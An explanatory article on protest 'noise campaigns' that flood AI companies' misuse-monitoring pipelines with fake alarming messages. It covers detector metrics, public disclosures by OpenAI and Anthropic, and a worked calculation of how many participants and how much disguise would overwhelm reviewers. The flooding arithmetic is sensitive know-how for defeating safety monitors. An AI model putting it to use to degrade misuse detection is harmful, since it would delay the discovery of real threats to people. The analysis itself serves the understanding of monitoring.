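# Collective noise campaigns against the monitoring of AI misuse

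## What a noise campaign is and which parts of a monitoring system it strikes

Companies that run AI chatbots check what people write to them for signs of planned violence, weapons work, fraud and other harmful use. This is called misuse monitoring. Software does most of the checking and passes some conversations to human reviewers. In the most serious cases, the company reports the user to the police or another authority, which is called a referral. After OpenAI disclosed that it scanned ChatGPT conversations and might call the police over threats to others, Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* described people as "incensed".

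A noise campaign is a protest in which many opponents of monitoring, none of them planning any harm, fill their chats with alarming words to try to stop the monitor from working. One precedent is Jam Echelon Day in 1999, when activists put suspicious words into their emails, hoping to overload an intelligence network. How such a protest could affect an AI company depends on which part of the monitor the messages reach and how closely they resemble real misuse.

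### Adding noise, hiding and leaving

The tactic is generally called obfuscation, which Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, two scholars of media and information, defined in a 2015 book as deliberately adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance and data collection. *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, an essay adapted from the book, describes the added material as noise modelled on an existing signal, so it has to resemble what the observer wants to find. They illustrate this with a spider that fills its web with decoys of itself. The decoys are poor copies, but they delay an attacking wasp by a second or two, which is long enough for the spider to escape. Their earlier paper, *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, allows for an even more modest aim, making it slower or more expensive to separate bad data from good.

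Many of their examples protect one person at a time. TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Nissenbaum helped to develop, sends fake search requests to make a search company's profile of the user unreliable. In a noise campaign, many people act together against the monitoring system as a whole. Howe argues in *Surveillance Countermeasures* that a web service may manage to filter out one user's fake requests but will find it far harder when tens of thousands of users send them. That is plausible as long as they send different things, but if they all paste the same paragraph, one rule can filter out every copy.

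Evasion differs from a noise campaign, although writers on surveillance often group the two together. People who evade a monitor have misuse to hide and try to avoid flags, the automated marks that send a conversation or account to further review, while participants in a noise campaign have no misuse to hide and try to trigger as many flags as they can. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (Smart, 2021), a survey of ways to resist machine surveillance, counts as obfuscation both spectacles that researchers designed to fool facial recognition, which are a tool of evasion, and clothing whose prints trigger licence-plate readers and fill their databases with junk, which is a source of noise. The distinction matters to whoever runs the monitor because evasion produces missed cases and noise produces false alarms, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. In practice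 the two activities can overlap, because a large number of false alarms makes it harder to find any participant who really is planning harm, whether or not the other participants would want that.

Protesters could also leave. Smart describes the "data strike", a boycott in which users jointly withhold their data, and "protest non-use", in which people abandon a platform over its surveillance. Either one leaves fewer conversations to monitor. Brunton and Nissenbaum argue for staying and adding noise because people lose too much by refusing when credit, work and social life all depend on systems that collect data. They had phones, bank cards and search engines in mind. Chatbots are easier to give up than phones, though perhaps not for someone whose job depends on a chatbot.

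An advertiser who sends ordinary spam wants to reach a reader and treats the filter as an obstacle, whereas a protester aims at the filter and the people behind it. It is more useful to divide protest traffic by whether it is meant to deceive. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (Laufer and Grupen, 2022) makes this distinction for telephone lines on which the public reports crimes or other matters to an authority. It separates deceptive reports, from people who hope to fool the operator, from trolling, by people who expect to fool nobody. Applied to chatbots, the distinction is between recognisable noise, such as jokes, copied text or bare lists of words, and disguised noise, which resembles real misuse closely enough to need individual review. A reviewer may be able to dismiss ten thousand copies of a joke with one decision, but may have to judge ten thousand well-disguised messages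 one by one.

### One conversation's path through a monitor

Suppose a user types, "My talk went badly and my boss is going to kill me." This sentence could pass through much the same stages in any large monitor, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) follows roughly this order.

The first stage is detection, and the simplest detector is a keyword list, which compares the text with a stored set of terms. If "kill" is on the list, it flags the sentence about the boss and any question about a murder mystery that uses the word. If it also matches parts of words, it flags a request for help with weedkiller. A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a piece of text is to belong to a category, here misuse. Raschka (2026), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, traces the development of such programs from "bag-of-words" models, which count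 words and ignore their order, to language models, which process each word in relation to the words around it. A language model should pass the sentence about the boss, because the speaker is the one in trouble and the phrase is a stock exaggeration, though every classifier makes mistakes. Noise is therefore easier to produce against a keyword list, which a single word can set off, than against a good classifier, which will not flag the same word in its usual, harmless uses.

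Some detectors now assess the whole conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes a method that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then returns a brief assessment: whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether Claude refused, a priority score for human review, and one sentence of explanation. A detector of this type treats an alarming phrase in an obvious protest as part of the protest.

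Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. Triage then puts the flagged conversations most likely to be real cases at the front of the queue, for example by using a priority score like the one in Anthropic's method. Human reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the account's past behaviour, then decide whether to dismiss the flag, escalate it or act on it. The monitor's review capacity is the number of conversations they can assess in a given time. OpenAI has described the reviewers who handle suspected plans to harm others as "a small team", in a passage that Al-Sibai quotes.

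If the reviewers find a violation, the company can warn the user, restrict the account or close it. The user can usually appeal, and somebody has to read the appeal, so a wrongly punished protester adds to the workload twice, once at review and once on appeal. In *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI reserves the right to act against people who misuse the complaints process. Some of the theory of obfuscation assumes an observer without this power to punish. Balsa (2023), in *Privacy engineering through obfuscation*, analyses chaff, or fake user activity, against an observer who knows about the chaff and does everything possible to see through it, but who never blocks or alters what users do.

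Referral to law enforcement is the last and rarest stage. According to the arrest report in a Florida case from October 2026, Claude's safety systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office, a human review followed, and the matter then reached law enforcement. Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK published *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). The user faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). A participant in a noise campaign could therefore face consequences much more serious than a closed account.

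### Four measures of a detector

Four quantities describe how well detection works. The base rate is the share of all conversations that are real misuse. Recall is the share of real misuse that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are real misuse. The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, but they can differ greatly.

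Suppose there are 100,000 conversations in a day and 100 of them are real misuse, a base rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that the detector has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All conversations | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Only one harmless conversation in a hundred sets off an alarm, yet precision is 80 out of 1,079, or about 7%, so more than nine in ten of the conversations that reach the reviewers are harmless even on an ordinary day with no protest. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, doesn't help here, because a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate in this example. Google warns developers against using accuracy for rare events.

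The base rate in the example is invented, but the detector is close to a real one. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on the model Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, at a false positive rate of 1%. A company cannot count the misuse that all of its detectors miss, so any published recall is an estimate based on a substitute for the true count, in this case the stronger classifier's flags.

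If protesters add 1,000 harmless conversations and all of them are flagged, the queue grows to 2,079. Precision falls to just under 4%. The false positive rate doubles to about 2%, even though the detector hasn't changed, because the rate depends on what harmless people happen to write. Recall stays the same because the same 80 real cases are in the queue, so any damage has to come from what people do with the queue afterwards.

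### Five things a campaign could achieve

People who build obfuscation tools are repeatedly asked "But does it work?", as Brunton and Nissenbaum remark in the International Workshop on Obfuscation's *Workshop Report*. Speakers at the workshop suggested several measures of success, including money, the time needed to undo the obfuscation, and political effect. Noise can damage a misuse monitor in four ways, and there is one way a campaign can succeed without damaging the monitor at all.

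Most obviously, a noise campaign could overwhelm the reviewers. If the reviewers in the example can assess 1,100 conversations a day, they normally just keep up. With the protest messages in the queue and no triage, they reach only about half the queue, including about 42 of the 80 real cases. The other real cases wait, and a delay that may be harmless in a fraud case could be disastrous when someone is planning a shooting. If triage puts the protest messages last, however, the reviewers still reach all 80. Whether noise overwhelms a monitor therefore depends mostly on how well it is disguised as real misuse, and its volume matters much less when triage can tell the two apart.

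The operator could also respond by raising the alarm threshold. This shrinks the queue but generally lowers recall. Google explains that a higher threshold tends to produce fewer false positives and more missed cases. The operator, under pressure from the noise, does this damage itself, and the damage outlasts the protest if nobody lowers the threshold again. Raising the threshold also works poorly against disguised noise, because messages that score as high as real misuse stay in the queue while ambiguous real cases with middling scores drop out.

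A noise campaign can also do slower harm by corrupting training data. Companies improve classifiers with examples labelled by people or other programs, and the output of one detector can help shape the next. Zhang and colleagues mention that self-assessment has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. A hurried reviewer who marks a protest message as real misuse creates a false label, as does one who dismisses a real threat as more protest. Smart calls deliberate interference of this sort data poisoning, the standard term. Laufer and Grupen describe "poison reports", false reports that the platform believes and that then weaken its ability to recognise true ones. Both depend on the error going unnoticed. A correctly labelled protest message might be useful to a developer as another training example of harmless text that sounds alarming.

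The operator might also give up monitoring because it has become too expensive or too embarrassing. Wrongful bans and a police visit over a joke would make bad headlines. Companies do sometimes retreat from surveillance technology. Smart recalls that in June 2020 several large firms stopped selling facial recognition under pressure from researchers, protesters and their own employees, though noise played no part in that account and the firms were dropping a product. A company that dropped misuse monitoring would risk the opposite complaint, that it did too little to prevent violence. Tech Times UK notes that legal battles are already under way on both sides of that question.

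Finally, a campaign can seek publicity without having any technical effect. Brunton and Nissenbaum accept the "mere gesture" of registering discontent as a legitimate use of obfuscation. Smart gives the example of the Dazzle Club, whose members walk through London in make-up designed to confuse facial recognition, but whose real purpose is to protest against its use by the police. Brunton said in an interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *How to hide your digital trail in plain sight* that the deceit need not convince anyone, so long as it provokes a response. By this standard, a campaign that didn't delay a single review could still achieve what its organisers wanted if it got people talking about who reads their chats.

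Organisers who want both publicity and disruption need different messages for each. Laufer and Grupen observe that humour and trolling are more likely to go viral but may be less effective as obfuscation. If thousands of people enjoy passing a message on, a reviewer or a decent classifier can usually recognise it easily.

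## What AI companies disclose about their monitoring and its workload

AI companies have published a fair amount about how they check conversations, but much less about the numbers that would help an outsider judge how vulnerable a monitor is to a noise campaign: how many conversations it flags on an ordinary day, how many of those flags are false, and how many more flags the reviewers could handle. Most of the public argument has been about OpenAI.

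### The parts of OpenAI's monitor

In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI names classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists as detection tools. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer, which should help them tell a threat from a figure of speech. Hash matching reduces a file to a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known files. A blocklist is a stored list of forbidden items. OpenAI doesn't say there which tool handles which kind of misuse, but according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), it uses blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to find child sexual abuse material. Typed messages can't set off a detector that looks for copies of known images, so a campaign that relied on alarming words would mostly affect the classifiers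 and reasoning models.

OpenAI also looks beyond single messages because, the company explains, a message that seems harmless on its own may be part of a more worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. This could help reviewers during a protest, since an account with one afternoon of threats after two years of recipes and spreadsheets probably belongs to a protester. But it also makes each review slower, because the reviewer has to read the account's history as well as the message.

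Some cases reach OpenAI without an automated flag. Users can report a chat shared with them, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Investigators also search for particular kinds of abuse, such as activity that could defraud or scam people, according to OpenAI's 2024 report under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. In early 2025 its investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. An investigator who starts from a known scam doesn't need an automated flag, so some detection could continue even if a protest stalled the queue of flags.

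OpenAI says people review what its software flags because automated systems may pick up worrying signals without fully capturing intent or nuance.

Cases that point to serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI reserves this stage for "a limited subset of cases". It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. This flexibility makes sense because someone planning an attack may never type out the whole plan. It also means that disguised noise takes more work to review, because reviewers can't dismiss a threat just for being vague.

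Bans could shrink a protest as it goes on. When OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it aims to revoke the user's access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a further, automatic response. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone shows signs of fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if it ends several chats for that reason, as Constantin reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). A protester who kept typing threats might therefore have a chat ended and then their account paused before producing many flags. But a false alarm could interrupt a novelist or a frightened teenager before any person had looked at the conversation.

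Anthropic seems to follow a similar sequence, judging by the arrest report in the Florida case. Its researchers have also published accuracy figures for the self-assessment method. OpenAI's April post has more detail on what happens after a flag but no accuracy figures.

### Reviewers of misuse and raters of answers

Many people besides the reviewers who look for misuse read ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts, and sometimes whole conversations, according to Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on leaked internal documents. The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies so that OpenAI can improve them. The documents show them training ChatGPT, for example, to be less flattering and not to present itself as human. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information from the prompts first,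 but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

These contractors assess the chatbot's answers and would struggle to investigate anyone without usernames, so they shouldn't be counted as capacity for reviewing misuse. A protest message might well appear in the material they rate, but the time they spent on it wouldn't delay a decision about a threat.

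Protesters could make the opposite mistake. Someone who is upset to learn that strangers read ChatGPT conversations may be objecting mainly to Project Lily. Jamming the misuse monitor would not affect that project, and would mostly burden a different, much smaller group of people.

### The dispute over calling the police

In *Helping people when they need it most*, an August 2025 post largely about users in mental distress, OpenAI said it sent the conversations of users who were planning to harm others through "specialized pipelines" to a small team that could ban accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI might refer the case to law enforcement. It did not refer users who talked of harming themselves.

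Al-Sibai collected objections from many readers, who pointed out that armed police can make a mental health crisis worse, and from people with professional concerns. Charles McGuinness, an AI developer, cited Edward Snowden's revelations that technology companies had cooperated with government surveillance, and thought it reasonable to suspect that "interesting" chats were already going to the US government. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about confidentiality for criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes. The disclosure also seemed to conflict with a recent call by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for users to have the kind of privacy that patients have with doctors and clients have with lawyers.

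Al-Sibai also raised the problem of swatting, in which someone poses as another person and makes violent threats so that the police raid the victim. Swatting and noise campaigns both work because it is hard to judge from text whether a threat is sincere, but swatting needs only one false alarm instead of a great many. A company that became quicker to call the police would make swatting easier.

Some people thought the critics had prompted the policy themselves. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the free speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, called it an "entirely predictable course correction" after lawsuits and a press campaign blamed OpenAI for what unwell users did.

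OpenAI has also been criticized for not reporting a user to the police. Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user named Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence. An automated system flagged the posts and escalated them to staff, and about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Management decided against it. A spokesperson later said the activity had not met the company's threshold, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", so OpenAI had only blocked the account, The Decoder also reported. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar became the prime suspect in a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

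In April, Altman told the community he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". OpenAI's post on community safety, published a few days later, did not mention Tumbler Ridge, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed out. Families of the victims sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit in the injuries and deaths, NBC Palm Springs reported in *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had pushed for the company to alert the authorities more often, while its lawyers argued for users' privacy. Companies that run chatbots had no clear obligation under US law to report a user who disclosed a plan for violence, according to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026).

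In the Tumbler Ridge case, the automated detection worked, and the flag reached people who took it seriously before the company made its disputed decision. That single account occupied about a dozen employees, which gives some idea of how much staff time a hard judgement can take. Few flags can receive that much attention, but a disguised protest message that reached this stage would take up far more of the company's time than one that a reviewer dismissed in a minute. After Tumbler Ridge, reviewers also have more reason to escalate when in doubt. Protesters who imitated real threats would probably find it easier to take up reviewers' time than in August 2025, and they would run a greater risk of a police visit.

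### What the published figures measure

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a little more than two a day. When it published the number in October, it did not give a total for any earlier quarter or the number of users and conversations behind the referrals, as Rijo noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The company also did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, or how many led to arrests.

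The Wall Street Journal reported in May that OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to the summary in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. The newspaper and the company may define a referral differently, but if they don't, 200 in a quarter is a pace of 800 a year, 27 to 53 times the earlier rate. The number of dangerous users seems unlikely to have grown that fast. It is more plausible that OpenAI became more willing to refer cases after Tumbler Ridge, although better detection may have contributed.

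OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports in support. One concerned a farmer in Brazil, aged 36. The authorities alleged that for two months he had written to ChatGPT about planning to murder his son, who was eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which passed it on to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, according to Rijo's summary of the report. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI supplied only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The other report was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. OpenAI chose these two cases from more than 200, so they cannot establish how often a referral is justified.

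A referral comes at the end of the process, so it reveals little about how busy the reviewers are. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes their workload more directly. Its summary says "a tiny group" has to trawl through millions of ChatGPT messages and "cannot keep up" with the disturbing content. If that is still true, OpenAI's reviewers have a backlog before any protest starts. However, the article opens with the recollections of a woman who "used to feel" as if she read people's diaries for a living, so it may partly describe an earlier period. "Cannot keep up" could also mean that the team was hours or weeks behind.

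OpenAI's other published figures are much larger but measure different work. The company sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child exploitation cases, between January and June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. That is about 700 a day, more than 300 times the rate of referrals over violence. In an earlier report on child safety, OpenAI explained that it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content, so the number of offenders is probably smaller. The total shows that a company can handle many reports when it can compare much of the material with known files, but reviewers have no equivalent files to help them decide whether a user means what he has typed.

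Government agencies also send OpenAI requests for user data. These are easy to confuse with referrals, in which the company approaches the police. Agencies request either what users wrote (content requests) or other account data (non-content requests).

| Requests OpenAI received | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

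All three roughly doubled or tripled in half a year. In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. The growth suggests more work for the staff who deal with the authorities. Those staff may or may not also review flags.

In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with indicators of suicidal thinking, according to Particle.news' *Families Tie Suicides to ChatGPT*. The estimate gives a sense of how much sensitive material passes through ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how many of these conversations reached a human reviewer. A small team could not have read them all.

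One outside test examined how OpenAI handles complaints about ChatGPT's own answers, which is related to monitoring users for misuse. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders. They then reported the 20 most harmful responses through OpenAI's online form. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI staff may have read the reports without replying, and the staff who handle violent threats may be much quicker. Still, the result gives little reason to assume that OpenAI had spare reviewers.

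### No noise campaign against AI monitoring on record

There appears to be no public record of an organised noise campaign against an AI company's monitoring, though the backlash of August 2025 would have been an obvious occasion for one. In the Slashdot thread *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* (2025), users of the technology forum complained about "thought crime", joked about searching for ways to dispose of a body, and advised each other not to write down their crimes. None of them proposed that everyone should type threats at once. One thread is weak evidence about hundreds of millions of users, but these technically minded users were the sort of people who might have thought of it.

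Several commenters described producing noise on their own. One said he typed all kinds of things to see how the chatbot would respond. Another claimed he had been "testing the envelope" when ChatGPT reported him to the company and he received an email about it. If such behaviour is common, OpenAI's reviewers already deal with a small but steady number of insincere alarming messages, and its classifiers have probably had plenty of examples to learn from. A campaign would then differ in its volume and coordination.

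The lack of a recorded campaign doesn't show that one would fail. People may not have thought of it, may have feared losing their accounts, or may have been content just to complain. A small attempt could also have happened without anybody outside the company noticing. OpenAI doesn't publish daily counts of flags, so outsiders couldn't see a sudden jump, and a company whose reviewers had been overwhelmed by fake threats for a week would have good reason not to disclose it.

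### The numbers that are missing

Outsiders can't calculate the number of flags from the number of referrals without knowing what share of flagged conversations lead to a referral. If one in 50 did, the published figure of 200 referrals would imply about 10,000 flags in the quarter, or roughly 110 a day, and a protest that produced 10,000 flags would equal three months of normal work. If only one in 5,000 did, there would have been a million flags, or nearly 11,000 a day, and the same protest would add less than one ordinary day's work.

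OpenAI also left out of its October post other counts from the middle of the process that would narrow the range. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no number for chats ended, accounts banned or accounts paused, and did not define the "warning signs" that lead ChatGPT to respond more cautiously.

The disclosures also omit error rates, meaning how often the monitor flags a harmless user or misses a dangerous one, although OpenAI does publish results for other safeguards. In an evaluation of how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that safe responses had improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. It also graded the summaries that carry safety-related context into a conversation, which scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy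 over more than 4,000 evaluations.

If its reviewers are usually right, a company could calculate precision fairly easily from the share of flags they dismiss, but it could only estimate recall. Successful appeals would reveal some wrongful bans, but only among users who appealed. Rijo observes that OpenAI has promised "relevant data" in a Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, without committing to particular metrics.

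Spare capacity is the hardest of these numbers to obtain, and the one companies have the best reason to keep secret. If OpenAI announced that its reviewers could handle 500 more conversations a day, protest organisers would know how many they needed to generate to overwhelm them. Companies have much less reason to withhold the share of past flags that turned out to be false, which would help the public judge whether the monitoring was fair without giving protesters a target. On capacity, outsiders have only OpenAI's phrase "a small team" and the Pulitzer Center's "tiny group", without a headcount, the number of cases per reviewer or any measure of the backlog.

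## How many participants it would take: the arithmetic of flooding

Outsiders cannot calculate how many protesters it would take to flood a particular monitor, because the answer depends on numbers that companies keep private. Outsiders can still assume values for those numbers, work out the result, and see which assumptions affect it most.

### Why most alarms are false before any protest starts

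Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real misuse, depends on the base rate, recall and the false positive rate:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all conversations that are real misuse and set off the detector. The denominator adds the harmless conversations that also set it off. If misuse is rare, recall is multiplied by a tiny base rate, while the false positive rate is multiplied by 1 minus the base rate, which is almost 1. For most flags to be real, the false positive rate therefore has to be even smaller than the base rate.

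The formula is a form of Bayes' theorem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied it to software that looks for intruders on computer systems. Its example is a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

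More than 20 years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reported that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false positive rates of around one in 100. Rates as low as one in 1,000 were rare.

Engineers can raise precision by reducing false flags, without finding any more misuse. In early tests, OpenAI's new classifier for images of child sexual abuse flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones, so each flag was about twice as likely to be right (Technopolis News, *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings*, 2026).

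### A flood in numbers

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose an AI company handles 100 million conversations a day and 100 of them are dangerous, a base rate of one in a million. Its detector has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%, so it flags 90 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, a precision of about 0.9%. The reviewers can read 20,000 conversations a day, so they can read every flagged conversation and find all 90 dangerous ones in about half their time.

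If 100,000 protesters send five alarming messages each, all in separate conversations, and the detector flags 60% of them, that adds 300,000 flags and precision falls to 0.03%. If the reviewers read the queue in random order, they get through about 6% of it and find about 6 of the 90 real cases.

Suppose the company then adds a triage step that removes 99% of the protest messages, keeps the ordinary false alarms, and wrongly drops 5% of the real cases. About 3,000 protest messages remain, and the reviewers can again get through the queue in a day, finding about 86 real cases. But if triage removes only half the protest messages, they find about 11.

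| | Queue | Real cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10,090 | 90 |
| Protest, no triage | 310,090 | 6 |
| Triage removes 50% of the noise | 160,086 | 11 |
| Triage removes 90% | 40,086 | 43 |
| Triage removes 99% | 13,086 | 86 |

The break-even point is the share of the noise that must survive triage to fill the reviewers' spare capacity. Of their 20,000 review slots, ordinary false alarms take 10,000 and real cases take 86, which leaves 9,914. That is 3.3% of the 300,000 flagged protest messages. Below that share, the reviewers still read everything. As the share rises further, they gradually miss more real cases. At 5%, they would find about 68 of the 86.

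The same calculation can be turned round to give the number of participants needed to fill the spare capacity:

participants = spare capacity ÷ (messages per person × share flagged × share that survives triage)

| Noise that survives triage | Participants, 5 messages each | Participants, 100 messages each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no triage) | 3,300 | 165 |
| 50% | 6,600 | 330 |
| 10% | 33,000 | 1,650 |
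| 1% | 330,000 | 16,500 |

Multiplying the number of participants by ten has the same effect as multiplying the surviving share by ten. But recruiting a hundred times as many protesters is extremely hard, while the surviving share could easily be a hundred times higher for a carefully written fake threat than for a pasted joke. A well-disguised campaign of a few thousand people could therefore do more damage than a recognisable one of a hundred thousand.

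Spare capacity matters more than total capacity. If the company doubled the number of conversations its reviewers could read, to 40,000 a day, its spare capacity would triple and it could let 10% of the noise through to them. If they could read only 11,000, it could let through 0.3%, even though they would still keep up on an ordinary day.

The assumed capacity of 20,000 conversations a day is probably too high. At five minutes each, reading them would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts without a break, which is hard to reconcile with the "tiny group" at OpenAI that Pulitzer Center described. If such a team is already behind, every protest message that reaches it delays its other work.

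The figure of 100 dangerous conversations a day may also be too high for violence serious enough to report, since OpenAI's disclosed referrals come to only about two a day. For milder harms, it could be much too low. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with one of its models would violate its harassment policy, though this counts the model's replies, not users' messages. The assumed number of dangerous conversations greatly affects precision but has little effect on the damage. As long as real cases make up a tiny part of the queue, the share of them that reviewers reach depends on the size of the queue and the review capacity.

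### Published false positive rates

The assumed false positive rate of 0.01% is lower than the rates developers have published for misuse classifiers on ordinary traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Anthropic's protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons work on real Claude traffic in December 2025. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, down from 0.38% for an early 2025 version. These rates include any real misuse, but misuse is so rare that the false positive rates must be nearly the same.

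Classifiers make many more mistakes on harmless text that resembles misuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the earlier Anthropic system, the false positive rate was 1.5% on one set of chemistry exam questions and 26% on a much harder set. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in tests of ways for Google to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmless look-alikes included requests to explain a famous data breach or to check code for weaknesses. One method tested was a probe, a small program that reads the internal activity of the AI model it guards.

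| Classifier | Ordinary traffic | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2025 | 0.38% | 1.5–26% |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | 0.05% | not given |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 14–20% |
| Google, selected probe | 0.7% | 7–11% |

Google's figures for ordinary traffic come from harmless coding requests. Kramár and colleagues set their probes' thresholds so that a mistake on ordinary traffic counted 25 times as much as a mistake on a look-alike. That weighting makes sense when few requests are look-alikes, but a noise campaign would add many more of them.

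The assumed 60% flag rate for protest messages is well above these rates for look-alikes, but the people who wrote the look-alikes weren't trying to set off an alarm. Even if the detector flagged only 15% of protest messages, the protest would add 75,000 flags, leaving reviewers with far too much to read. Without triage, they would find about 21 of the 90 real cases.

Some false positives are deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" that makes real misuse less likely to slip through. The margin was especially wide when the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic said the safeguards would send users to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. The safeguards had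 a much larger effect on specialised questions. Fable 5's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as wrong answers, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports. By contrast, Anthropic estimated that a separate restriction, on using the model to develop frontier AI, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026).

Most of these classifiers block an answer or switch the user to another model, and a person may never see the flagged conversation. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the company in the example would have 50,000 false alarms a day, and without triage its reviewers would find only 36 of the 90 real cases even on a day with no protest. At 0.38%, ordinary users would produce 380,000 false alarms, more than the whole protest would. A large company with detectors like these can't show every flag to a person, so it must already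 have some way of dismissing most false alarms, and protesters would have to get past that too.

Published figures can also make a monitor look less burdensome than it is. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that its monitoring system had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on a deliberately difficult set of examples, but it doesn't give the corresponding false positive rates. Recall alone doesn't show how much harmless traffic is flagged, since a detector that flagged everything would have 100% recall. In one configuration tested in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), the false positive rate was either 11.7% or 1.5%, depending on how the evaluators counted cases sent for review. Either way, 68.5% of all traffic went to a reviewer.

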